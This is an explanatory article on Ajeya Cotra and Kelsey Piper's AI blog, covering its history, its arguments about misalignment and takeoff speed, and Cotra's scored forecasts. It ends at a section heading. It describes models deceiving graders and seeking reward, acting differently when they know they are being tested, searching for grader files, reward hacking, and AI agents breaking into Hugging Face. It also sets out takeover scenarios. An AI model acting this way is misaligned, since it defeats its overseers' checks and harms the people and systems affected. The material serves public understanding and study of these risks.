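# Planned Obsolescence: Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog on advanced AI

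## What the blog is, who writes it and how often it appears

*Planned Obsolescence* is a free blog about where artificial intelligence is heading and how to keep very capable AI systems doing what people want. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher and grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, started it in 2023. New posts appeared often until October of that year. Luca Righetti, a researcher, wrote two guest posts in 2024, and Cotra resumed the blog without Piper in January 2026.

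Cotra and Piper describe the blog's subject as "AI futurism and AI alignment". On the futurism side, transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, so a person with "short timelines" expects powerful systems within years rather than decades. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. A system that sells advertising exactly as its owner wishes is therefore aligned, even if the advertising does little good. One of the blog's first posts, "'Aligned' shouldn't be a synonym for 'good'", covers this distinction.

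### The founders

Cotra worked on forecasting before the blog. She has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley, and her early work at Open Philanthropy included estimating when transformative AI might arrive, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a short 2024 biography from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. She also compared the expected benefits of funding work on different global catastrophic risks, and worked on "worldview diversification", the practice of dividing a budget among worldviews that imply different spending priorities. By 2024 she was leading the foundation's grants for technical research on catastrophic risks from AI and sat on Redwood's board.

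Cotra left Open Philanthropy at about the time it became Coefficient Giving, in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). She spent part of her last year there on strategy for the foundation's AI giving. When Rob Wiblin interviewed her on 20 October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he introduced her as a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy. A note published with the interview gives her new job as member of technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. By early March 2026 she was mentioning METR on the blog as her workplace, so she changed jobs between the interview and then. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* page describes her work as threat modelling and risk assessment for loss of control, which means working out how AI systems could slip out of human control and how likely that is.

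Cotra's change of job affects how her posts should be read. In 2023 her employer funded AI safety researchers. In 2026 she forecasts, among other things, the results of METR's own measurements, and she writes about an incident that she investigated herself. Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, introduced her as one of the three people who wrote the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days after the report came out, Cotra (2026) published her own account on the blog, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She noted at the top that the opinions were hers and not those of her employer or fellow investigators. The post therefore draws on inside knowledge of the investigation but is not an independent check on it.

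Piper came to the blog through journalism. She studied symbolic systems at Stanford, where she founded the university's effective altruism group (effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good). She then led the writing team at Triplebyte, a company that screened engineers for technology firms. According to the EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper* entry, she joined Vox in September 2018 to write for its Future Perfect section, and by August 2022 had written more than 300 articles on subjects from cash transfers and deworming to the pandemic. Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* reported that The Argument, a new magazine of liberal opinion and reporting, hired her in August 2025. In June 2026 the magazine still listed her as a staff writer covering AI, technology, science and politics.

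### Aims, name and audience

Cotra and Piper said they started the blog to make their thinking about advanced AI more accessible. Both had thought for years about what would be hardest in making advanced AI go well, in the technical work and in policy, but much of that thinking was unwritten or in long technical reports. They said the blog was mainly for people who do not read LessWrong or the EA Forum, the two discussion sites where arguments about AI risk had largely taken place until then, though they expected some regulars there to find a few of the posts interesting.

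Planned obsolescence ordinarily means designing a product to wear out or go out of fashion so that customers will buy the next one. On this blog, human decision-makers are what may become obsolete. In *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra summed up the first post, "What we're doing here", as an attempt to think ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. The blog's tagline is blunter: "Thinking ahead to a future where AI decides everything".

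Each of the early posts came with a recording in a synthetic voice. The founders, Cotra and Piper, used Descript Overdub, a commercial voice-synthesis tool, to train a model on each author's voice. In *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, they asked listeners to excuse any stiltedness because the model was still being trained. The newest episode in the audio feed is a post from October 2023.

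One EA Forum reader immediately asked the founders to put every post on the forum as well, to avoid having to check another site. The founders replied that they planned to publish too many posts to copy them all, aiming for a fairly high volume, but might reconsider if enough people asked. Another reader suggested a monthly forum post with links, and warned that the blog would lose readers if it never crossposted. Three years later, the first reader's request has more or less been met, as the forum's staff now copy Cotra's posts over with her permission and add a notice that she may not see the comments.

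It is less clear whether the blog is still meant for the general public. The style is still conversational, and Cotra usually explains a measure when she introduces it. But Cotra (2026) begins *Six milestones for AI automation* by addressing readers who already have a "powerful AI" milestone "of choice" and an opinion about how far off it is, and few people outside the field have either. The early posts on what "aligned" means, or on whether AI could speed up economic growth, are easier for newcomers.

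### The publishing record

The blog opened with seven posts. Besides the introduction and the piece on the word "aligned", they included "Situational awareness", "Playing the training game", "Training AIs to help us align AIs" and one on the disagreements among alignment researchers. At least six more followed by October 2023, and their titles show the subject widening from alignment to the pace of change and what people stand to gain or lose by it: "AIs accelerating AI research", "Continuous doesn't mean slow", "The costs of caution", "Could AI accelerate economic growth?", "Language models surprised us" and "Scale, schlep, and systems". (Schlep is tedious labour, in this case the engineering that turns a raw language model into a usable product.)

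The regular posts ended with Cotra's "Scale, schlep, and systems" on 10 October 2023. The blog's listing on Ghost, the publishing platform that then hosted it, shows only two later posts, both by Righetti: "Dangerous capability tests should be harder" (20 August 2024) and "OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear" (21 November 2024). Both are about how AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The founders had said from the start that they might invite guests.

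No post from 2025 is on record. The next one with a firm date is Cotra's set of predictions for 2026, published on 14 January of that year, almost fourteen months after Righetti's second piece and more than two years after her own previous post. On 5 January, she had posted an essay on the EA Forum, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), proposing that people stop arguing over whether "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) already exists and watch instead for AI systems that could survive and multiply without humans. She did not explain the gap in the blog's posts in her January predictions or in the follow-up she wrote in early March. Her jobs in those years are public knowledge, but she has not connected them with the gap, and Piper has not publicly given a reason for it either.

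After January, posts appeared about once a month until early April. "Takeoff speeds rule everything around me" came out around February, "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)" in early March and "Six milestones for AI automation" on 3 April. The next known post is from 14 August, when Cotra (2026) reviewed ten of her January predictions in *Hurtling through 2026*. Her post on the Hugging Face attack followed on 28 August and is the latest on record. She added to it two days later, after readers asked what she expected to happen next.

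The blog moved from Ghost to Substack, which publishes posts both on the web and by email. It moved after Righetti's post of November 2024 and no later than April 2026, most likely with the January restart. Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed 20 *Planned Obsolescence* issues on Substack in April 2026. Only four of those can be posts from January onwards, and the earlier posts number fifteen (seven at launch, six later in 2023 and two by Righetti), so Cotra evidently moved the old archive too. Reletter also classes the blog as weekly, but the dates of the posts do not support that.

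It also lists Cotra as the only author. Piper wrote none of the posts known to have appeared since October 2023, so her last contribution came in the blog's first months. In August 2026 Platformer, a newsletter about the technology industry, called the blog Cotra's Substack. That fits the 2026 posts, but the blog's early posts were a joint project with Piper, a journalist.

### Among other newsletters on AI

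Several newsletters cover similar topics, most of them on a much steadier schedule. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a very long digest of AI news and argument by himself every week. In *AI #197*, the issue of 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) apologised for being behind even after going back to covering a full seven days. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes Import AI, which he describes as a newsletter about AI research. It had reached number 471 by the end of August 2026, and a typical issue covers a handful of new papers or events, with a paragraph on why each one matters. These newsletters suit a reader who wants last week's news better than *Planned Obsolescence* does, because the blog can go months without a post.

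The closest publication in subject is the Substack of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". Its tagline is "Preparing for a world with AGI", and it publishes periodic updates to its members' timelines. Cotra does something similar when she registers predictions and scores them in public. The main difference is that the AI Futures updates present the views of several forecasters who work together, including their disagreements, while Cotra's forecasts are her own. The blog's original audience was closer to that of the AI Safety Newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which promises that readers need no technical background. But that newsletter, which had reached issue 80 by around the end of August 2026, reports and summarises developments, whereas Cotra and Piper set out to explain their own thinking.

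The blog publishes essays, each on one question, which weekly newsletters then cite. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made him much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines. At the end of the item, he referred readers to "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations", from the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Cotra's post on the blog.

Substack displays likes and comments but not reader numbers, and the counts for *Planned Obsolescence* are modest. In April 2026 Reletter recorded 67 likes for the January predictions, 69 for the post on takeoff speeds and 107 for Cotra's post admitting that she had underestimated AI. "Six milestones" had 67 likes and 37 comments after six days, and later had 98 likes and 47 comments. The Hugging Face post was an exception, with 324 likes within about a day.

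## Its arguments about misaligned AI and the speed of change

In the blog's launch posts, Cotra and Piper argue that ordinary training could produce an AI system that works against its developers, and that people might have very little time to react. They reason from how companies train AI models to how a very capable model would probably behave, and in 2023 they had little else to go on. Most of the posts contain no experiments.

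### The training game

The argument about misalignment starts from situational awareness, Cotra's term for a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train it and when they are testing it. In a passage quoted in the forum entry *Situational Awareness*, she defines it as "a cluster of skills" that includes understanding one's position relative to those in power. The term does not imply consciousness. A model picks up this knowledge, like its knowledge of chemistry or Python, because it helps with the tasks. In her talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra imagines a model that works out that its developers have probably hired crowd workers to rate its answers, and that those workers expect an AI model to sound a certain way. Such a model can earn better ratings than one that knows only the subject matter.

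"Playing the training game" argues that graders' mistakes can lead training to favour models that seek high scores over honest ones. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. But graders miss errors and like some answers for bad reasons. In an invented example, a model does 100 tasks, and graders prefer a bad answer to a good one on five of them. An honest model gives the good answer every time and scores 95. A model that aims for a high score gives good answers on 95 tasks and the answers graders prefer on the other five, so it scores 100. Because both models give good answers on the same 95 tasks, training can only distinguish them on the five tasks where the graders are wrong, and it rewards the score-seeking model on those.

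Better grading narrows the gap but doesn't put the honest model ahead. If the developers correct four of the five errors, the honest model scores 99 and the grade-seeker still scores 100. If they correct all five, both models score 100, and training rewards them equally.

Cotra made this argument before the blog began, in the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. It describes Alex, an imaginary model that a company trains with human feedback on everything from software to novels. Alex plans well and understands its situation, so it notices when a deceptive answer would earn more reward, and training pushes it to give such answers. Alex behaves this way only while people are in control. Cotra thinks this path likely leads to takeover because a system that wants reward and has become powerful enough may do better by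 seizing control than by pleasing anyone.

That last step is much more speculative than the others. It requires a model that pursues reward, or some other goal that good scores protect, even in situations unlike any in its training, and not just one that habitually tells graders what they want to hear.

Alex is misaligned as "'Aligned' shouldn't be a synonym for 'good'" defines the term, because it knowingly disregards what its developers intended. Fixing that misalignment would not address the danger of a dictator using an obedient system.

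### What later models do

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing company Apollo Research, concluded that gaming the training process had gone from theory to reality. The talk put the rate of test awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). These are different models, so the figures do not show how fast any one system changed. Models wrote about "what the grader wants" and searched for files with names like "grader.py". A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested and less when they strengthened it, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

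A study listed in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* and also published by OpenAI tracked this kind of reasoning in OpenAI's o3 and newer models. The reasoning increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve the models' capabilities. This fits Cotra's argument well, since she had predicted that training for capability alone would produce it, even if no developer wanted it.

The grading errors are real too. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers who use reinforcement learning for tasks such as programming run into "reward hacking", in which a model scores highly through a solution that nobody intended. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay that counts the Hugging Face attack as egregious misalignment, calls reward hacking the first potentially serious danger of this type to appear. It distinguishes intricate hacks, like the bizarre move sequences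 early systems found in Atari games, from a general tendency to cut corners. The general tendency is the closer match for Alex because it carries over to new tasks, while an intricate hack is much like overfitting and is of little use elsewhere.

The motive remains in dispute. The forum essay *Demand characteristics* takes its title from psychology, where the term refers to people guessing an experiment's purpose and changing their behaviour to suit. Language models are trained on text about human feedback, reward models and alignment tests before any of these are applied to them. They can guess what a test is for, and reinforcement learning strengthens the guessing because it happens to score well. The essay reinterprets results from Apollo Research and OpenAI in this way and concludes that misaligned goals are not needed to explain them.

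In the invented example, such a model would still get the five tasks wrong, so this is hardly a defence of current training. But it changes what to expect from a stronger model, because guessing a tester's wishes gives a system no reason to seize power. Test scores cannot easily distinguish the two kinds of model, because both give graders what they want. The evidence so far supports Cotra's claims about the training game much better than her claims about takeover.

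### Help from models that nobody trusts

"Training AIs to help us align AIs" proposes a way to use these systems anyway. A model that aims only for a high grade will do good safety research if people can recognise such research and grade it accordingly. It might look for bugs in code or flaws in another model's answers, and a person could check each one it reported. The early models would not need to be aligned as long as they were too weak to do better by rebelling, so the safety work has to stay ahead of their growing abilities.

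People can confirm that a reported bug is real, but they cannot easily tell whether the model reported every bug it found. Nevertheless, by October 2025 the proposal was close to industry policy. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to rely increasingly on AI in their safety work. She thought that checking everything would slow people down, but that stopping the checks too early could give the systems the power to take over.

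### Whether to slow down

In spring 2023 the blog discussed how to get more time to address these problems. An open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had just asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) argued for slowing down immediately and slowing down further later. She thought the most important pause would come just before a model able to make humans obsolete, and that it should last as long as the alignment work took.

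Piper was lukewarm about the letter itself. Most companies could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway, so the request would have affected almost only OpenAI. Its rivals could use the time to catch up, and OpenAI might respond with a bigger training run than it had planned. She preferred to require outside audits for dangerous capabilities before companies trained each new generation.

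A reader's comment on the Planned Obsolescence post summarised a harsher objection from Matthew Barnett, a critic of the letter. AI improves in small steps partly because no company can make its training runs a million times larger overnight. Under a ban on large runs, better chips and algorithms would accumulate unused, and if a war or a change of government policy ended the ban suddenly, AI could improve in one enormous jump. This "hardware overhang" grows with the length of the ban, so the objection applies more strongly to Piper's plan of long, repeated pauses than to the letter's six-month pause, and she does not answer it in her post.

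*The costs of caution* takes seriously the case against slowing AI down. Piper almost certainly wrote this post too, since the author refers back to an earlier call to move more slowly. It replies to Josh Cason, who had asked on Twitter what a moratorium would mean for people with terminal illnesses. About 150,000 people die every day, and nearly all of those deaths are preventable in principle. About 27 million people would die during a six-month delay, although AI would have prevented only some of those deaths. The author writes of grandparents in their nineties for whom fast AI progress may be the best hope of living more than a few more years, but still wants to go slowly because a catastrophe may be irreversible.

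The case for delay is that a later cure still helps everyone born afterwards, whereas extinction would end the benefits entirely. How much delay this justifies depends on how much each extra year lowers the risk, and the post includes no estimate of that.

Several forum readers doubted the benefits. One pointed out that scientists designed the covid vaccines very quickly and that trials and manufacturing took most of the time, so more researchers would not have helped much. Another replied that even with years of trials, AI arriving in 2035 could bring a cancer cure forward from 2200 to 2040. A different reader asked why companies would share new cures with the poor when people already die of treatable diseases. Others thought the dilemma was partly avoidable, because one could restrain large language models and let medical AI go ahead. Someone replied that an AI as good with viral genomes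 as GPT-4 was with language would itself threaten civilisation.

### AI research that speeds itself up

The posts on speed explain why Piper thought there might be so little time. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would quickly surpass them by far. In *AIs accelerating AI research*, Cotra (2023) argued that the process would start earlier than this. Researchers were already giving simple jobs to language models, and one she knew had put off all coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down. Each generation of models would do more of the work of building the next, so progress could speed up long before any single system surpassed people at everything.

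A loop of this kind need not lead to explosive progress. Suppose one generation of AI systems takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of generations fits into two years, since 12 + 6 + 3 and so on never passes 24. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the last, the doubled speed only offsets the doubled work, and every generation takes twelve months. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, judged that AI systems could now automate a major part of AI research and development, which means that the loop Cotra described is running. This does not establish whether the loop speeds up research faster than the research gets harder.

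Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, argued in two guest posts that advanced AI could bring rapid change. In "Could AI accelerate economic growth?", he concedes that most new technologies don't change the pace of growth, but argues that advanced AI might, because it could greatly increase the effort that goes into inventing other technologies. "Continuous doesn't mean slow" responds to readers who found gradual progress reassuring. As Cotra and Piper summarized it with the audio version, a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year, even if the models improve smoothly throughout. The workforce would grow so suddenly because the chips that trained a model can also run many copies of it. Davidson's multiplier would turn 500 researchers into 50 million, but they would all have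 to share the available chips for their experiments.

### AI that could do without people

The milestone Cotra proposed in January 2026, self-sufficient AI, also covers the physical world. To keep multiplying indefinitely after all humans had died, a population of AI systems would have to run its own robots, factories and power plants, mine quartz and turn it into chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran short. She chose this milestone partly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. She thought such a population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The most extreme of the six automation milestones she proposed later is well beyond this point.

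Her forecast assumes that companies will automate the chip industry almost as soon as they can. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, doubts this. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and Lee in the magazine Asterisk, compares their forecasts. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He pointed to Starship, whose sidewalk robots were already delivering lunches well six years earlier. The company has grown since but is still far from operating everywhere. He argued that a useful robot must also be cheap and easy to repair, while a human body can work for decades. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave a remainder that still needs someone on site, such as at a mine in Chile. Chip factories also depend on knowledge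 that workers have never written down.

Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. She also pointed to a route that skips humanoid robots, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory work and develop tiny self-copying machines. Lee thought this might take decades too. They agree on watching the production, cost and reliability of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and that agreement is more useful than either number. Cotra would like someone to count the people today's AI systems depend on. She guesses tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over might need only a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

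### Years of progress in a year

*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), published on 12 February 2026, argues that the old disagreement over timelines has shifted to takeoff speed, which is how quickly the world changes once AI can do the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. Many people who worry little about extinction now expect something they call AGI within a few years, but they disagree with Cotra about how fast change would follow. The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Both terms are vague, so Cotra suggests measuring progress in physical technology instead. She starts with the average pace of the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the thinking that scientists in those fields do, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace each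 calendar year would bring. If one year of battery research achieved what used to take ten, the answer for batteries would be ten.

On the fast view, AI research accelerates inside computers and produces something far beyond human intelligence within months, while physical technology changes little. Then technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software. Progress builds more gradually, and people see physical signs of it before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only speed research up modestly or stop it from slowing down.

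Much of the policy dispute follows from this number. A six-month lead in AI could decide a war if it produced weapons centuries ahead of a rival's, but would matter far less if they were only six months ahead. The number also affects how useful a pause would be. Cotra supports a year's delay if it gives people a year to get used to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the fullest statement of the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean a technology like electricity or the internet. They argue that inventing AI methods, making products from them and deciding to use those products each have their own speed limit, so the large economic effects should take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. They regard the usual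 concept of superintelligence as incoherent, and they think drastic measures against it would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

Cotra put her case to Narayanan in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle the unusual cases in a job such as booking travel, but will often have to learn them by doing the work inside real organisations, which takes time. Cotra asked what would happen if a model could carry over skills from fields where data are easy to collect. That is a better question than whether AI is "normal", because researchers can test it with experiments. If skills carry over well, one of Narayanan's main reasons for expecting slow change becomes weaker, though companies would still need time to change how they work.

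People who take an intelligence explosion seriously also disagree about the odds. Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep improving AI through software alone. Erdil sees too little evidence that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data could keep making AI better for long enough to matter. Kokotajlo thinks that AI will probably take over the whole research process in 2027 and that progress will then speed up a lot, which would soon remove weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data.

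Erdil does not side with the normal-technology view, though. He and Kokotajlo both called for a serious plan, and the one-in-five chance Erdil gives an intelligence explosion within about two years is alarming by most standards. His median date for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

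## Its forecasts of AI progress and how they have scored

Many of the blog's forecasts include a date and a number, which makes them easier to check than its arguments about misalignment. The blog first covered AI forecasting in 2023, when Cotra and Piper examined how badly other people's forecasts had done.

### The surprises of 2022 and 2023

*Language models surprised us* (2023), which Cotra wrote with Piper's help, is about whether experts really failed to foresee ChatGPT. The main evidence is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021 with money from Open Philanthropy. Superforecasters, people who consistently beat experts at predicting events, forecast the best AI score in June 2022 on two tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. The best model had previously scored 44%, and the forecasters expected 57%,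 but the result was 68%. MATH has problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The forecasters expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress.

How accurate the MATH forecast looked depended heavily on timing. The paper with the 50% score came out one day before the deadline, and the best published score before it was about 7%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Over a longer period, they clearly underestimated the pace of progress, since they had expected models to reach 52% only in 2025. One forum reader also thought the test was easier than its reputation suggested. Many of the questions need only a standard method, and the human scores of 40 to 90% came from people who had an hour to do 20 problems by hand.

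Experts did no better on everyday tasks. In a mid-2022 survey, they thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. Cotra expected spending to be the next surprise. Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100–180 million, while she expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. AI companies rarely publish these costs, so her forecast is hard to score. She asked researchers to register their forecasts for 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's experience suggested that practice helps, since the results for his second set of predictions, for July 2023, were close to the middle of his ranges.

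*Scale, schlep, and systems* (2023), also by Cotra with Piper's help, explains where the progress had come from. Most of it came from scale, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Companies can scale up by buying more or better chips, or by finding training methods that get more out of each calculation. Schlep is the engineering work around a model, such as connecting it to a search engine or retraining it on examples of one kind of task. ChatGPT used basically the same technology as InstructGPT, an earlier model that few people outside research had tried, but it had a simple chat window and reached 100 million users in two months.

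The two also reinforce each other. Asking a model to write out its reasoning improves its answers only if the model is large enough, and larger models gain more. Cotra and Piper therefore expected good results from letting a model work on one question for days while writing notes to itself. They also expected much better agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps), although the best-known one at the time, Auto-GPT, kept doing research and rarely moved on to the task itself. Both forecasts have held up well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists four drivers of recent progress, including longer thinking time and better software around agents.

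### The 24-hour forecast

In December 2024, Cotra followed her own advice and registered predictions for the end of 2025. She overestimated the models' performance on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the industry's annualised revenue, predicting about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion.

The first of her predictions for 2026, published on 14 January, was about the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and uses the time they take as each task's length. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

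In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would have given about 19 hours by the end of the year, so the trend pointed to slightly less. Cotra thought progress might have sped up and set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

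She did not raise it enough. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, contrasts METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months with recent growth of about ten times a year. Opus 4.5's time horizon would have reached about 16 hours in a year at the old rate and about 48 at the new one, which is above even Cotra's 80th percentile. Todd made the same mistake in his early 2025 forecasts, many of which fell about halfway between the slow and fast trends.

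Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated the horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even at the old doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to more than 30 hours by December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured at all.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the human times for long tasks were often guesses. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. To estimate accurately the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that length, and it was running out of tasks that the model usually fails. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that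 David Rein of METR had warned people on Twitter to take the noise seriously. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Almost all of Cotra's January range lies above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score this forecast cleanly.

### Whether a month-long task exists

Better tasks would fix the noise, but Cotra also doubts that the measure still makes sense for work lasting weeks. An hour-long bug fix is almost impossible to split between people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes several years of work nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do at once. An arithmetic test with 100 questions may take nearly an hour, but it is a set of 100 tasks that take 30 seconds each. METR likewise does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a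 thousand-hour task.

If long projects are bundles of short ones, agents that reliably handle 80 hours of work could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some planning and assigning the pieces and others doing them. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people would, so she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large share of software. A colleague of hers suggested measuring how long a project would take a large team, rather than one person.

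The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in spring 2026, put the 50% horizon between a month and several years for software work that needs few new ideas and is easy to check. A model can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. Greenblatt thought the horizon on such work was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies it was two or three times shorter.

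Differences that large make a single number a poor basis for predicting when AI will take over a profession. The AI Futures Project had used time horizons to forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says this method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to that point.

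### Ten tasks

In the January post, Cotra also made predictions about ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. In August, she scored the predictions early, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. The table gives her verdicts, with one later change in mathematics.

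| Category | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: **done** | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: **not done** |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests: **unclear** | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: **not done** |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph: **not done, but close** | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry: **not done** |
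| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell on Steam: **probably done** | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that beats or equals a named favourite: **not done** |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: **done** | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference: **disputed in August, done since** |

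Some of these forecasts were easy to judge. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. Judging others depended on Cotra's impressions. She could find no public example of an AI agent organising a birthday party from start to finish, although every component seemed to exist. Fable's assessment was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, Sol's was that it probably hadn't, and she leaned towards Sol's.

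The dispute over the mathematics paper was about the writing. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra at first counted the forecast as met, but several people replied on X that agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. She then called the item ambiguous but beaten "in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though formal validation could take several years. Top journals would hardly reject the best of these results for clumsy prose, so it is reasonable to count the forecast as met.

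AI's results so far are about what Cotra's probabilities implied. She gave five of the ten tasks an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance, so the expected total was five, with four from the first group and one from the second. AI has managed four so far, counting the visual novel, and the short film could make it five by 31 December.

It is weak evidence that the probabilities were right, though. If the ten tasks were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see seven or more successes about one time in nine. If the correct probabilities had been 90% and 30%, the expected total would have been six, and one year's results can't reliably distinguish an expected total of six from one of five. The tasks also aren't independent. A single better model could make films, games and party planning easier at once, so the ten results contain less information than ten independent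 ones would.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes alone hardly supports this. Five successes spread evenly over the year would have meant about three by mid-August, and she had two clear ones, one probable and one disputed. She based her view more on how easily AI passed some of the tests, especially in mathematics. She also noted that the list was biased because she had partly chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which AI tends to be better at.

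In the January post, Cotra gave low odds to four extreme events in 2026. She put a 10% chance on AI research being so automated that the leading company could fire its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave 5% to AI that outdid the best human expert in every field, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Other forecasters told her that the 10% looked high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she said it felt about right again, because she could no longer point to a trend that ruled out automation soon. None of the four events has happened.

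### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

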